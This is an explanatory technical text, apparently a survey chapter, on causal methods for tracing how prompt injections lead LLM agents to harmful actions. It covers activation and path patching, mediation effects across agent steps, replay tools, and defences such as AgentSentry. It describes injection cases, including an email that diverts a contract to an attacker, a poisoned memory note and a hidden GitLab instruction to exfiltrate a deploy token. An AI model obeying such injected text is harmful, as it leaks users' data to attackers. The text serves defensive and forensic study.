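Activation patching is the current term for copying internal values from one run of a model into another. *PatchLens* (2026) describes the basic experiment, which uses two prompts and three runs. In the first two runs, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". In the third, it processes the Colosseum prompt with one internal value copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts towards "Paris", changing that value alone was enough to cause the shift.

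### One patch from the email to the tool call

In the contract case, an investigator with access to the model's internals could trace the injection's effect on the choice of recipient as follows:

1. Make a clean copy of the context, with an ordinary sentence of the same length in place of the injected one, so that every other token keeps its position.
2. Add the same partial response to both contexts, ending just before the recipient's address. Any plan in it should name no address, so that it suits both contexts.
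3. Run the model on the injected context and save the last token's state after layer 20. A state is the vector that represents a token at a given layer.
4. Run the model on the clean context twice, once unchanged and once with the saved state in place of its own.
5. In each run, compare the probabilities of the attacker's address and Alice's.

The outcome is the natural logarithm of the ratio of those two probabilities. If it is 4 in the injected context, −4 in the clean one and 2 in the patched run, the patch has produced 6 of the 8 units that separate the two contexts. The contexts differ only in the injected sentence, so those 6 units are due to it.

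The investigator can also copy the clean state into the injected run. If the outcome falls from 4 to −3, this patch has removed 7 units. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that this patch tests whether the state is necessary for the behaviour, while the reverse patch tests whether it is sufficient. The two results can differ greatly.

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, compared pairs of runs on simulated Slack tasks from AgentDojo. Both runs in a pair had the same user task, but the model followed the injection in one and resisted it in the other. Using a 7-billion-parameter model, they copied the layer-20 state of the last token before the agent's next action from one run into the other. Copying the state from a hijacked run into resisted runs raised the attack success rate to 65%, compared with 6% for a random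 state from the same layer. The reverse patch lowered the rate in hijacked runs to 15%.

A successful patch does not show where the model computed the decision. After the last layer, the final token's state alone determines the next token, so copying that state always copies the output. In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) took runs in which a 36-layer model obeyed an injection and inserted the average state from runs in which it had resisted. This had little effect up to layer 18 but stopped the model from obeying in about 90% of cases at layer 24. Replacing only the output of layer 24's attention heads worked in 21% of cases, as did replacing only the output of its feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Most of the signal had therefore formed in earlier layers, and Wen and colleagues describe layer 24 as a point of leverage.

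### Path patching

Patching one component can change everything after it. Path patching limits the change to a chosen route. Suppose one attention head copies the injected sentence's content to the full stop after it, and a later head reads the full stop when the model writes the address. The procedure in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) can test whether the later head depends on the earlier one:

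1. Run the model on both contexts and save every head's output.
2. Run the clean context again with the earlier head set to its output from the injected context and all other heads frozen at their clean outputs. Record what the later head would now have produced.
3. Run the clean context once more, changing only the later head's output to the recorded one.

The change in the outcome is the effect of the route from the earlier head to the later one and on to the output.

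Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extend this to any set of routes by giving each route its own copy of the input. Their example is a network with two functions, in which each layer adds its result to what it received:

$$G(x)=f_1\bigl(f_0(x)+x\bigr)+f_0(x)+x.$$

With a separate input for each of the four routes, this becomes

$$G_T(x_0,x_1,x_2,x_3)=f_1\bigl(f_0(x_3)+x_2\bigr)+f_0(x_1)+x_0.$$

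Each input acts as a switch, like the four in the drinking study. Suppose $f_0$ doubles its input, $f_1$ squares its input, and $x$ changes from 0 to 1. The total effect is 12. The route through both functions has an effect of 4 if its input, $x_3$, changes first and 8 if it changes last. The order matters because $f_1$ squares the sum of two routes.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues show that their calculation is a deterministic version of Pearl's path-specific effect. It avoids the recanting witness problem because software can compute $f_0$ twice, once with each value of its input.

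### Which assumptions re-running removes

Unlike an epidemiologist, a researcher can run a model on the same text under any intervention, as Vig and colleagues point out. If the investigator has the model's weights and the complete context, the assumptions from the previous section fare as follows:

| Assumption | When the investigator re-runs the model |
|---|---|
| No unmeasured confounding of the exposure with the mediator or outcome | Holds, because the investigator sets the email's text and keeps everything else the same |
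| No unmeasured confounding of mediator and outcome | Holds, because the software sets the mediator directly |
| Cross-world independence | Unnecessary, because the software can compute the mediator in one context and insert it into the other |
| No recanting witness | Unnecessary, because each route can have its own copy of a variable |
| Consistency | Open to a test: inserting the state that a run already had should leave the output unchanged |
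| Positivity | Can fail, because the inserted state may never occur with the rest of that run in normal use |

An ordinary patched run of the model outputs $Y(1,M(0))$, the quantity that critics of natural effects considered unobservable. The analyst still has to choose a baseline and a mediator, deal with interactions, and judge whether the patched states are realistic.

### Choosing the baseline and the mediator

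A patch can only trace what differs between the two contexts. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from an Italian version locates where the model represents the language, while patching from "The Louvre is in" locates where it handles the landmark. In the contract case, replacing the attacker's address with another stranger's address would trace where the model represents the address. To trace the decision to obey the injection, the investigator has to replace the whole instruction.

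The result also depends on which run supplies the inserted state. Wen and colleagues tested 600 prompts with injections inside retrieved text. Inserting the average state from resisted runs stopped the model from obeying in at most 43% of cases, and a random vector of the same size did just as well. In a separate set of 60 prompts, inserting a contrast between obeying and resisting simple direct attacks worked in 95% of cases, while inserting that set's own average worked in no more than 16%. A weak result may therefore reflect a poor choice of inserted state rather than an unimportant position in the network.

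A state carries many kinds of information, so an investigator may want to patch only part of it. Yu and colleagues estimated a direction in the model's states that separates instructions from data. When the model chose between a weather tool and a calculator, copying only the component along that direction changed 82% to 98% of choices at layers 18 to 22, compared with 4% to 7% when they copied everything else. They caution that this shows the model is sensitive to the edit but doesn't show how an unedited model uses the direction.

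The effect may also take routes the investigator left out. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested a standard account of how a small transformer repeats phrases from earlier in a text. The routes in that account explained only 28% of the behaviour by their measure, and adding more routes raised this to 49%.

*0-click indirect prompt injection with tool use*, a case study by the security research group Zenity Labs, traced an attacker's tool call back through a small model's internal features. An earlier, legitimate tool call seemed to matter more than the injected text, perhaps because the model was repeating a pattern. The graph of features was incomplete for earlier parts of the text, so this remains a hypothesis. An investigator who looked only at paths from the injected sentence would have missed the earlier call's apparent influence.

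### Hidden interactions in patching

In a transformer, each component adds its output to a token's state, so some information always bypasses the component that the investigator patches. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the two directions of patching therefore measure different effects. Let $a$ be the injected context, $a'$ the clean one and $M$ the patched component. The difference between the two measurements is the mediated interaction:

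$$\mathrm{INT}=Y(a)-Y(a',M(a))-Y(a,M(a'))+Y(a').$$

In the patch on the contract agent, the interaction is $4-2-(-3)+(-4)=1$. Inserting the injected state into the clean run gave the pure indirect effect, 6. Inserting the clean state into the injected run gave the pure effect plus the interaction, 7. Vaidvanathan and colleagues note that most studies now patch in the second direction, so their rankings of components include the interaction without separating it from the pure effect.

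They also prove what determines its size:

$$\mathrm{INT}=\delta_M^{\top}\,\bar H\,\delta_B.$$

Here $\delta_M$ is the change in the component's output between the two contexts, $\delta_B$ is the change in what bypasses it, and $\bar H$ is the average curvature of the remaining computation. The interaction is zero if either change is zero or if the remaining computation is linear over the relevant range. It tends to be small when the two contexts are nearly the same.

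The experiments fit this result. In GPT-2 small, the two directions ranked attention heads almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996, when the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. The correlation was lower on another task, completing "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary", when the replacement prompt contained three different names. It was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium.

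On the name task, the head with the largest pure effect (2.58) ranked only twelfth when patched in the usual direction, because an interaction of −2.28 reduced its measured effect to 0.29. Ranking by pure effects instead underrated heads that help detect a repeated name. They scored close to zero because the replacement prompt had no repeated name.

Groups of heads also interact. Patching all 144 heads lowered the model's preference for the correct name by 3.68 units, while patching only the 26 heads that earlier research had identified lowered it by 4.75. The other 118 heads raised the preference for the correct name when those 26 worked normally, but lowered it when the 26 were patched.

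The closest parallel for an investigator is the duplicated injection, because one component can make another look unimportant, just as the note does with the email. Running all four combinations reveals a component's interaction with the rest of the model, but identifying which components it interacts with requires patching them together. A baseline that changes only the injected sentence should also keep interactions smaller. Their size in real incidents is unknown because these experiments used simple completion tasks.

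### States the model would never produce

In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple proof that patching can create unnatural states. Suppose a state is a pair of numbers, and all natural states lie within a distance $r$ of the origin. Taking the first number from $(r,0)$ and the second from $(0,r)$ gives $(r,r)$, which is too far from the origin, at a distance of $r\sqrt{2}$. They also found that three common intervention methods produce states that differ measurably from natural ones.

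These departures are harmless for many purposes if they don't affect later layers, but misleading if they activate a pathway that natural states leave inactive, because the output may then support the investigator's hypothesis for the wrong reason. Copying a token's whole state avoids mixing two states in one vector, but the other tokens' states still come from a different run.

In a Zenity Labs experiment, changing two features related to the injected text probably disrupted the model. Amplifying them reduced the probability of a tool call from 76% to 38%, and reversing them reduced it to 46%. If the features simply promoted the call, the two changes should have had opposite effects. Stronger amplification made the output unintelligible.

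Control patches help to detect whether a patch changes behaviour merely by disrupting the model. Wen and colleagues took prompts on which the model resisted the injection 57% of the time. Inserting the average state from runs where the model resisted raised this rate to 93%, while the average from runs where it obeyed left it at 54%. A random vector of matched size lowered the rate to 15%, so disruption alone would not explain the rise.

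### The written plan as a mediator

The model's reasoning is a mediator that an investigator can read and replace without access to internal states. The software draws each token independently, given the text so far, so the mediation formula from the previous section applies without adjusting for confounders.

The investigator samples plans with the clean email in the context, then uses each plan as the beginning of a response with the injected email in the context, and counts how many of these responses make a harmful call. This gives the 40% in the earlier table. The interface has to let the investigator supply the beginning of a response.

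A plan consists of both words and the model's internal states for those words, and estimates of the direct and indirect effects can depend on whether the investigator replaces only the words or the states too. When only the words are inserted into a new context, the model recomputes the states, so any information about the email that was in the old states but not in the words counts towards the direct effect. It would count towards the indirect effect if the investigator also patched in the old states. To evaluate a safeguard that only reads plans, the investigator should replace only the words.

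Unnatural combinations can also occur in text. For example, a plan that gives the attacker's address looks odd in a context where that address appears nowhere else. If the model tends to correct the plan, the experiment will underestimate how much the plan contributed in the original run.

### Attribution graphs over generated text

Testing every sentence of a long response this way would take many runs. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* instead estimates how much each generated token or sentence depends on everything before it, then chains the estimates together. The estimates can come from any attribution method, including removal. The paper's method sets negative estimates to zero and scales the rest so that they sum to one for each generated token or sentence.

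If these scores form a matrix $A$, the total influence is

$$A(I-A)^{-1}=A+A^2+A^3+\cdots,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The first term counts direct influence, the second counts influence through one intermediate item, and so on. Suppose the plan takes 0.6 of its influence from the email and 0.4 from the rest of the context. The call takes 0.7 from the plan, 0.1 directly from the email and 0.2 from the rest. The email's total is then $0.1+0.7\times0.6=0.52$. A method that considered only direct influence would rank the email below the rest of the context.

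The paper tested this on maths problems with irrelevant sentences mixed in, and measured how many of the necessary sentences received a roughly equal share of the credit. Chaining improved this measure in 17 of 20 comparisons, and the average gain was 40%.

The calculation relies on strong assumptions. It discards negative scores, so Alice's real address gets no credit for making the harmful call less likely. It also requires influences to sum to one, which gives the context full credit even for words that the model would have written anyway. Finally, it multiplies and adds, so it cannot represent an interaction such as the −22 points between the email and the plan.

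Multiplying also assumes that the part of the plan an item changed is the part that affected the call. The contract agent's style guide might determine the plan's wording, while the call depends only on the address in the plan. If the plan is a single item in the graph, multiplying will wrongly attribute influence over the recipient to the guide. Splitting the plan into smaller pieces reduces this error.

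The paper presents the graph as a simplified model of how influence spreads, not as a description of the network's internal computation. Relaxing the constraints mostly gave worse results, and in some examples the values grew out of control or cancelled out. This suggests that the constraints help keep the calculation stable, but it does not show that influence in the model satisfies them. An investigator can use the graph to choose which sentence of the plan to replace, then re-run the model to measure the effect.

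## Path-specific effects across the steps of an agent

An agent may call its model many times between an injection and the harm it does, and each call depends on what the earlier ones produced. Mahale points out that a single pass through a model has no equivalent, because nothing later in the pass makes a new decision. An agent's step can have a large effect on the outcome but almost no direct effect, because it acts by changing what a later step does.

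### Plans, tool results and notes as mediators

Suppose the contract agent read the attacker's email and saved the memory note in an earlier session, and a search in the current session returns the email again. The agent writes its plan in one model call and sends the contract in the next. The email can affect the sending directly, through the note, through the plan, or through the note and then the plan. The drinking study had the same four routes, with BMI in place of the note and GGT in place of the plan, so an investigator again has 24 ways to divide the effect among them.

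The investigator blocks a route by holding its mediator fixed. If the mediator is a plan, the investigator puts the chosen text into the history. If it is a tool result, the software returns the recorded result instead of calling the tool. If it is a note, the software restores an earlier copy of the memory.

*Project Ariadne* (2026) describes a test that treats a written reasoning step as the mediator. The software replaces the step with a contradictory one, and the agent then regenerates all later steps. This can show whether the agent acts on its stated reasoning. But the agent might never have written the contradictory step itself, so the result is little help in estimating how likely the harm was.

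*Bridge Evidence* (2026) intervenes on a tool result. It deletes one of ten documents that a search returned, keeps everything before that step as recorded, and lets the agent continue. It attributes any later difference to the missing document. Attribution from a single replay is valid only if the agent is deterministic or reuses its original random draws. Otherwise the investigator needs many replays with the document and many without it.

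*EDGE* (2026) is a method for diagnosing failures in systems of several agents. A language model repairs one faulty step, and the agent then continues with every tool result fixed at its recorded value. The paper calls the resulting change in later errors a controlled direct effect, since it excludes any effect that would have passed through a different tool result. In the contract case, if the email had caused the agent to search the directory for the wrong person, this design would exclude the email's influence through that search result. The agent might also receive the recorded answer to a query it no longer made.

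### Causal Agent Replay

Shah's Causal Agent Replay, open-source software from June 2026, looks for the step that caused a failure. A rule supplied by the investigator scores the final outcome between 0 and 1. The software offers five interventions:

| Intervention | Example in the contract case |
|---|---|
| Redraw an action from the same model | Have the agent write its plan again |
| Force an action | Insert a plan that gives Alice's real address |
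| Replace a tool result | Return the search results without the attacker's email |
| Edit the history | Delete the memory note |
| Swap the model | Let a different model take over from the planning step |

To score a step's contribution to the outcome, the software keeps all earlier actions as recorded, samples a new action at that step, and lets the agent run to the end. It repeats this many times and compares the rate of bad outcomes with the outcome of the recorded run.

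In an invented example, the contract agent lists some files, writes its plan, looks Alice up and sends the contract to the attacker. Each time it writes a new plan, it has a 60% chance of choosing the attacker's address, and it always carries out the plan.

| Step redrawn | Harmful outcomes | Change from the recorded run |
|---|---|---|
| List files | 60% | −40 points |
| Write plan | 60% | −40 points |
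| Look up Alice | 100% | 0 |
| Send contract | 100% | 0 |

Listing the files doesn't contribute to the harm, but resampling that step makes the agent plan again, so it gets the same score as the plan. Shah's solution is the point-of-commitment rule, which selects the latest step whose confidence interval still excludes zero. Here it selects the plan, after which letting the agent decide again no longer prevents the harm.

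The selected step can depend on the number of re-runs. Suppose redrawing the final call produced a harmless call 2% of the time. With 100 re-runs, the interval would probably include zero, and the rule would select the plan. With 1,000, it would exclude zero, and the rule would select the call. An investigator should therefore look at the sizes of all the effects as well as the selected step.

Scoring one step at a time also gives misleading results when a failure needs two bad steps. Shah's software therefore estimates Shapley values for steps instead of context items. For each set of steps, it keeps their recorded actions, resamples the other steps, and measures how often the outcome is bad. It takes new samples each time a set recurs, because reusing a stored rate would make the results look more certain than they are.

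Shah tested this on a constructed model whose outcome is bad only if two steps both go wrong. The published total effect, $1-q^2=0.91$, corresponds to each step going wrong with probability $q=0.3$ when redrawn. If the steps are independent, the outcome is bad 9% of the time with neither step held, 30% with one held and 100% with both held. Each step therefore adds 21 points if held first and 70 if held second, an average of 45.5. The software's estimates were 44 and 45 points for these two steps, and close to zero for a third, irrelevant step. Redrawing one step at a time would instead give 91 points for the earlier step, because that also redraws the later one, and 70 for the later step. These add up to 161 points, more than the total effect of 91.

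Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools, and the method does not determine how much of a step's effect is direct. Shah suggests using common random numbers to isolate the direct effect, but these are hard to apply once the altered run's context differs from the original's.

### Mahale's four-step chain

Mahale takes up this problem with a constructed chain in which every effect can be worked out by hand. Steps 0, 1 and 2 are each a fair coin flip with the value 0 or 1. Step 1 is a retrieval, and steps 0 and 2 affect nothing. Step 3 is a tool call that copies the retrieval 90% of the time and does the opposite otherwise, depending on a random number $u_3$ between 0 and 1:

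$$a_3=\begin{cases}a_1 & \text{if } u_3<0.9,\\ 1-a_1 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}\qquad y=0.5\,a_1+0.5\,a_3.$$

In the recorded run, the four values were 0, 1, 1 and 1, and $u_3$ was 0.77, so the outcome $y$ was 1. Each effect is the average outcome after redrawing a step, minus this recorded outcome.

With fresh randomness, redrawing step 0 also redraws everything after it. The retrieval then equals 1 in half of the redraws, and so does the tool call. The outcome averages 0.5, which gives step 0 an effect of −0.50. Redrawing the retrieval gives that step the same effect. Mahale proves that the two scores are equal on every run of this chain, so no threshold on the score could separate the irrelevant step from the decisive one.

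With common random numbers, later steps reuse their original draws. Redrawing step 0 changes nothing, because the retrieval is the same as before. When the software redraws the retrieval, $u_3$ is still 0.77, so the tool call copies the new value. The outcome is 1 in half of the redraws and 0 in the other half, so the effect is −0.50.

To find the direct effect, Mahale redraws the retrieval but holds the tool call at its recorded value of 1. The outcome is then 1 or 0.5, with an average of 0.75, so the direct effect is −0.25. The remaining −0.25 of the total effect is the mediated effect.

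| Effect | Step 0 (irrelevant) | Step 1 (retrieval) | Step 2 (irrelevant) | Step 3 (tool call) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total, fresh randomness | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Total, common random numbers | 0 | −0.50 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Direct | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Mediated | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |

Redrawing the retrieval returns its original value half the time, so with common random numbers its measured effects are half as large as those of forcing the opposite value. Redrawing the tool call returns the original value 90% of the time, so its measured effect is only a tenth of the effect of forcing the opposite value. A step whose redraws always return the same action scores zero, however much it matters. In Mahale's example, the tool call always copies the retrieval, so redrawing the call never changes it and all its effects are exactly zero. Reporting how often redrawing changed the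 action exposes this problem. If redrawing never changed it, the experiment has not measured the step's influence, and the investigator can force a different action instead.

The recorded run also determines which direct effect this method gives. In the invented figures from the previous section, the harmful call occurs 87% of the time with the injected email and the plan written from it. Cleaning the email but keeping that plan lowers the rate to 70%, so the direct effect is 17 points. The direct effect is 39 points when starting from the clean run. The difference is the mediated interaction of −22 points. Mahale's mediated effect is the rest of the total effect, so it would include any such interaction. The four-step chain has no such interaction because its outcome is a simple sum.

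Pinning can also create a run that the agent would rarely have produced. In the chain, the agent would make the pinned tool call of 1 with a probability of 90% when the new retrieval stays at 1, but only 10% when it is 0. The two probabilities would average 50% whether the call copied the retrieval 60% or 99% of the time, so Mahale reports them separately. Only the cases in which the retrieval changed affect the estimate. If the pinned steps are implausible in those cases, Mahale advises treating the mediated effect as a bound rather than a precise estimate.

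Mahale also compared common random numbers with the point-of-commitment rule on 60 runs of the chain. The rule selected the tool call every time. With common random numbers, the retrieval had the largest total effect in 52 runs. Both answers are defensible, because the tool call was the last point at which a new decision could have changed the outcome, while the retrieval supplied the value that the call carried out. In the contract case, an investigator deciding where to place a last check would want the rule's answer, and one looking for the source of the attacker's address would want the answer from common random numbers.

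### When a decisive step scores zero

Common random numbers always give an irrelevant step a score of zero, but a decisive step can get the same score. Suppose that $u_3$ was above 0.9 in the recorded run, which happens one time in ten. The tool call then does the opposite of the retrieval. Because the software reuses $u_3$, this remains true after any redraw, and the outcome is

$$y=0.5\,a_1+0.5\,(1-a_1)=0.5.$$

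The outcome is the same whatever the retrieval returns, so the total effect of the retrieval is zero. If the retrieval was 1 and the tool call was 0, holding the tool call fixed and redrawing the retrieval gives an average outcome of 0.25 and a direct effect of −0.25. The effect mediated by the tool call is +0.25, which cancels the direct effect.

Mahale checked this with the software. Of 20,000 simulated runs, 9.74% had $u_3$ above 0.9. Mahale estimated the effects for 300 of these simulated runs, including 18 with $u_3$ above 0.9. In all 18, the retrieval's total effect was zero to within rounding error, although its direct effect averaged about 0.25 in size. More re-runs would not change this result, because the cancellation is exact. Redrawing the randomness also gives a score of zero in these cases, because the recorded outcome of 0.5 equals the average outcome after redrawing.

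The total effect is exactly zero only if the direct and mediated routes have equal weight. With a weight of 0.4 on the retrieval and 0.6 on the tool call, the retrieval's total effect in such a run would be 0.1 in size, compared with 0.5 in an ordinary run. An investigator could still overlook an effect that small. Pinning the later steps and measuring the direct effect separately would reveal the two opposing influences.

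### Why a mediated share can exceed one

An investigator may want to report the proportion mediated, which here is the share of a step's effect that passed through later steps. Mahale calculates it from the sizes of the effects, ignoring their signs. Statisticians have known since the 1990s that the proportion can exceed one when the direct and mediated effects have opposite signs. Mahale had planned to rank steps by this share before noticing the problem.

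Changing the outcome in the chain to $y=0.2\,a_1-0.8\,a_3$ shows what happens. With the same recorded values, $y$ is −0.6. Redrawing the retrieval with common random numbers changes the tool call to match, so the outcome is −0.6 or 0, with an average of −0.3. The total effect is therefore +0.30. If the tool call stays pinned at 1, the outcome is −0.6 or −0.8, an average of −0.7, and the direct effect is −0.10. The mediated effect is then

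$$0.30-(-0.10)=0.40,\qquad\text{and the ``share'' is}\qquad \frac{0.40}{0.30}=\frac{4}{3}.$$

A step that acts only through later steps has a share of exactly 1, so ranking by share would place this retrieval above it, even though part of the retrieval's influence is direct and works in the opposite direction. Such opposing effects can easily occur in agents with a checking stage. Mahale's example is a retrieved document that supports approving an application but also causes a later verification step to raise a flag. In the contract case, the email might supply the attacker's address and also prompt the agent to check that address against the directory.

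Mahale computes a share only if the direct and total effects have the same sign and the direct effect is no larger than the total. The second condition is needed because a direct effect of 0.5 and a mediated effect of −0.3 give a total of 0.2, which meets the first condition but yields a share of 1.5. Mahale leaves the share undefined in such cases and reports how many there are, because rounding a share of 4/3 down to 1 would make a step with opposing effects look like a pure mediator. A step with no effect has no meaningful share either. An earlier version of Mahale's software gave such steps a share of zero, which wrongly implied that they had an entirely direct effect.

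### AgentSentry's four re-executions

AgentSentry, the defence by Zhang and colleagues, re-runs the agent whenever new content arrives from a tool, a search or memory. The aim is to test whether the user's request or this content is determining the next action. There are four conditions:

| | Content as received | Content sanitized |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | Original, $\mu_o$ | Original, sanitized, $\mu_{os}$ |
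| Neutral prompt | Masked, $\mu_m$ | Masked, sanitized, $\mu_{ms}$ |

Under the neutral prompt, the agent has to summarise the available content and propose a tool call if the content suggests one. The prompt does not mention the user's goal. Sanitizing keeps relevant facts and removes instructions. The software scores the severity of each proposed action: 2 for a call that sends data or changes something, 1 for a call that only reads data or for text that drifts from the user's goal, and 0 for anything else. The symbols in the table stand for the average scores.

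Zhang and colleagues define three effects from these averages:

$$\mathrm{ACE}=\mu_o-\mu_m,\qquad \mathrm{IE}=\mu_m-\mu_{ms},\qquad \mathrm{DE}=\mu_{os}-\mu_{ms}.$$

The average causal effect (ACE) is the effect of the user's request with the content as received. The direct effect (DE) is the effect of the request with sanitized content, and the indirect effect (IE) is the effect of the content under the neutral prompt. The paper states that ACE = DE + IE, apart from sampling error.

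This identity is false in general. Suppose the agent proposes to send an email whenever the injected content is present and does nothing when the content is clean. The scores are then 2 (original), 2 (masked), 0 (masked, sanitized) and 0 (original, sanitized). ACE is $2-2=0$, while DE + IE is $(0-0)+(2-0)=2$. Substituting the definitions shows what the gap consists of:

$$\mathrm{ACE}-(\mathrm{DE}+\mathrm{IE})=(\mu_o-\mu_{os})-2(\mu_m-\mu_{ms}).$$

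The identity therefore holds only when sanitizing the content lowers severity exactly twice as much under the user's request as under the neutral prompt, which there is no reason to expect.

The mistake comes from treating the content as a mediator of the request. In ordinary mediation analysis, changing the cause also changes the mediator. Here the software replays the same content whether it uses the request or the neutral prompt, so ACE includes no effect that passes through the content. ACE and DE are both controlled direct effects of the request, measured with different content. IE is the effect of the content itself.

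A sum that does hold follows from the definitions:

$$\mathrm{ACE}+\mathrm{IE}=(\mu_o-\mu_m)+(\mu_m-\mu_{ms})=\mu_o-\mu_{ms}.$$

This is the combined effect of replacing the neutral prompt with the request and the sanitized content with the original. In the example it is 2, and all of it is due to the content.

The paper's own worked case breaks the stated identity too. The user asks the agent to schedule a lunch, and the attacker has hidden an instruction in a calendar entry. Zhang and colleagues report ACE, DE and IE at six points in the run, from which the sums follow:

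| Point in the run | ACE | DE | IE | DE + IE | ACE + IE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

ACE differs from DE + IE at the first four points. Because severity ranges from 0 to 2, the values at points 2 and 3 are possible only if the four scores were 2, 2, 0 and 0, as in the example above. Zhang and colleagues suggest monitoring the gap between ACE and DE + IE to check the analysis, but a gap of 2 here comes from the faulty formula rather than noise.

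At the first point, the request leads to a contact lookup when the content is clean, and the injected content leads to a mailbox search under the neutral prompt. Both calls only read data, so both score 1, and switching between the request and the neutral prompt seems to make no difference. The severity score can therefore hide a change of action. The ACE is also normally zero when nothing is happening, as at the last two points.

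The detection rule raises an alarm only if IE is large enough. In addition, either ACE must have been falling or IE rising over the last few steps, or the original run must already have a severity above zero. The rule uses neither DE nor the faulty identity, so the error doesn't undermine AgentSentry's benchmark results, but an investigator should not report DE and IE as parts of ACE.

The four runs indicate when untrusted content took control, but not which item did. Sanitizing the email and the note together prevents one from hiding the effect of the other, but the investigator still has to test them separately. AgentSentry also treats the agent's own earlier text as part of the trusted history and keeps it the same in all four runs. If an earlier plan already gives the attacker's address, the agent may repeat the harmful call even with sanitized content, in which case IE will be too low.

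### Errors that enter through memory

When an agent has long-term memory, a wrong answer can affect later turns by two routes. The memory system may save it, or the user may ask a follow-up question that assumes it is correct. In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated these routes in simulated 15-turn conversations. At the third turn, they replaced the model's answer with either a correct version or an erroneous one that differed from it in a single fact.

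The software sent one version of the answer to the memory system and one to a model playing the user. Each could receive either the correct answer or the error, which gave four combinations. Because each route had its own copy of the answer, the design avoids the recanting witness problem, as path patching does. Each conversation then developed freely, so the effect of the memory route includes any later questions that the corrupted memory helped to produce.

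The researchers built 144 conversations in six categories, such as a user's preferences, plans and routines. They kept only those in which the error entered memory and the correct answer left memory free of it. That gave 125 conversations for a Qwen model and 120 for an OLMo model, both with 7 billion parameters. The results therefore cover only cases in which the system saved an error, and probably overstate the importance of memory when saving often fails.

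One turn later, the error appeared in the models' ordinary answers more often than in the clean conversations, by 58 percentage points for Qwen and 64 for OLMo. After 12 turns, these differences had fallen to 4 and 7 points. But ordinary follow-up questions often have nothing to do with the false fact. Direct questions about it after one turn produced differences of 94 and 77 points. An agent that has stopped repeating an injected claim may therefore still have it in memory.

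Memory was the stronger route for most measures, including the direct questions. The interaction between the routes was mostly negative or near zero. Xiao and colleagues suggest that once one route has produced the error, the other adds little, much as with a duplicated injection. The error gradually faded in a memory system that continually rewrote a summary, but stayed in memory at a high rate in one that stored each exchange separately.

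The researchers then tried repairing the Qwen model's conversations a few turns after the error, using the system that rewrote its memory. The table shows how much more often answers to direct questions contained the error than they did in clean conversations, averaged over the remaining turns.

| Repair | Remaining difference | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8 points | – |
| Restore the dialogue only | 12.9 points | 27.5% |
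| Restore the memory only | 5.3 points | 70.2% |
| Restore both | 0.3 points | 98.3% |

The two separate reductions add up to almost exactly the joint reduction, so the routes interacted little by this measure. For the contract agent, the results suggest deleting the note first but also cleaning the conversation history. However, the experiment used ordinary factual errors and simulated users, whereas an attacker could write text designed to make an agent save it again.

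Language models judged whether each answer contained the error. When Xiao and colleagues repeated all 35,280 judgements with a different model, that model found the error in fewer answers, but the direction of every total effect stayed the same.

### Graphs built from logs

Re-execution takes many model calls and requires a run that the investigator can restore. *Causal Detection of Multi-Step LLM Agent Attacks* (Mothukuri and Parizi, 2026) presents CausalTrace, a detector that instead builds a causal graph from the agent's recorded actions. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to add a reaction to an issue on GitLab, a site for sharing code. Hidden text on the page tells the agent to create a deploy token, a kind of access credential, and send it to the attacker. The agent opens the settings, creates the token, builds a web request and sends it. Each action could be legitimate, but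 together they form a path from a stranger's text to an outside address.

*Causal Detection of Multi-Step LLM Agent Attacks* describes a graph of an agent's steps. An edge means that one step uses another's data, passes trust to it, or makes it possible. The software follows untrusted content through the graph to recover the chain from the injection to the harm. It then uses the graph to calculate whether the harm would still have happened if the injection had been blocked. This takes little model computation and doesn't require running any tool again.

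The calculation is only as reliable as the graph, and a log of the contract run would look the same whether the email or the note caused the outcome. According to *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace agents' behaviour, software can record which tool result a step used, but whether the outcome depended on that step is an inference that requires replay, removal or a comparable test.

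Logs are still useful for finding routes to test. In *Tokengeist*, Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026) trace a statement back through a transcript by applying an attribution method repeatedly. They find the turns that most influenced the statement, then the turns that influenced those, and so on until they reach text from the user or the application's developer. In one example, an airline agent told a customer that travel insurance would cover a full refund. A single round of attribution pointed to the preceding cancellation result, which didn't mention insurance. Further rounds led to the agent's earlier decision on eligibility, and then to the customer's health reason and an insurance record.

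Across four open models, single-round attribution found 11% to 38% of the original sources, while repeated tracing found 82% to 94%. Language models produced the reference answers, with some human checking. These answers record where information came from, so the scores do not measure whether removing a source would have changed the outcome.

AgentTracer can also trace attacks across sessions. If a suspicious action leads back to a memory note, it can search older logs for the tool call that wrote the note and join the two sessions' graphs. In an exploratory test on 45 such attacks, it located the injection point in more than 85% of cases. It works less well when the logs contain tool calls but no record of the agent's reasoning.

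*EDGE* combines logs with re-execution. It starts with possible causal links between errors in recorded runs, then repairs the earlier error and re-runs the agent to see whether the later one still occurs. Links that pass this test always stay in the graph, and links based only on the logs supplement them. An investigator could likewise use the contract agent's log to list the routes from the email to the call, then re-run the agent to test the ones that a repair would have to block.

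## How attribution accuracy is tested and what the tests found

To test an attribution method, researchers need cases where they already know the right answer. They get these cases in three main ways, each with a different standard of correctness.

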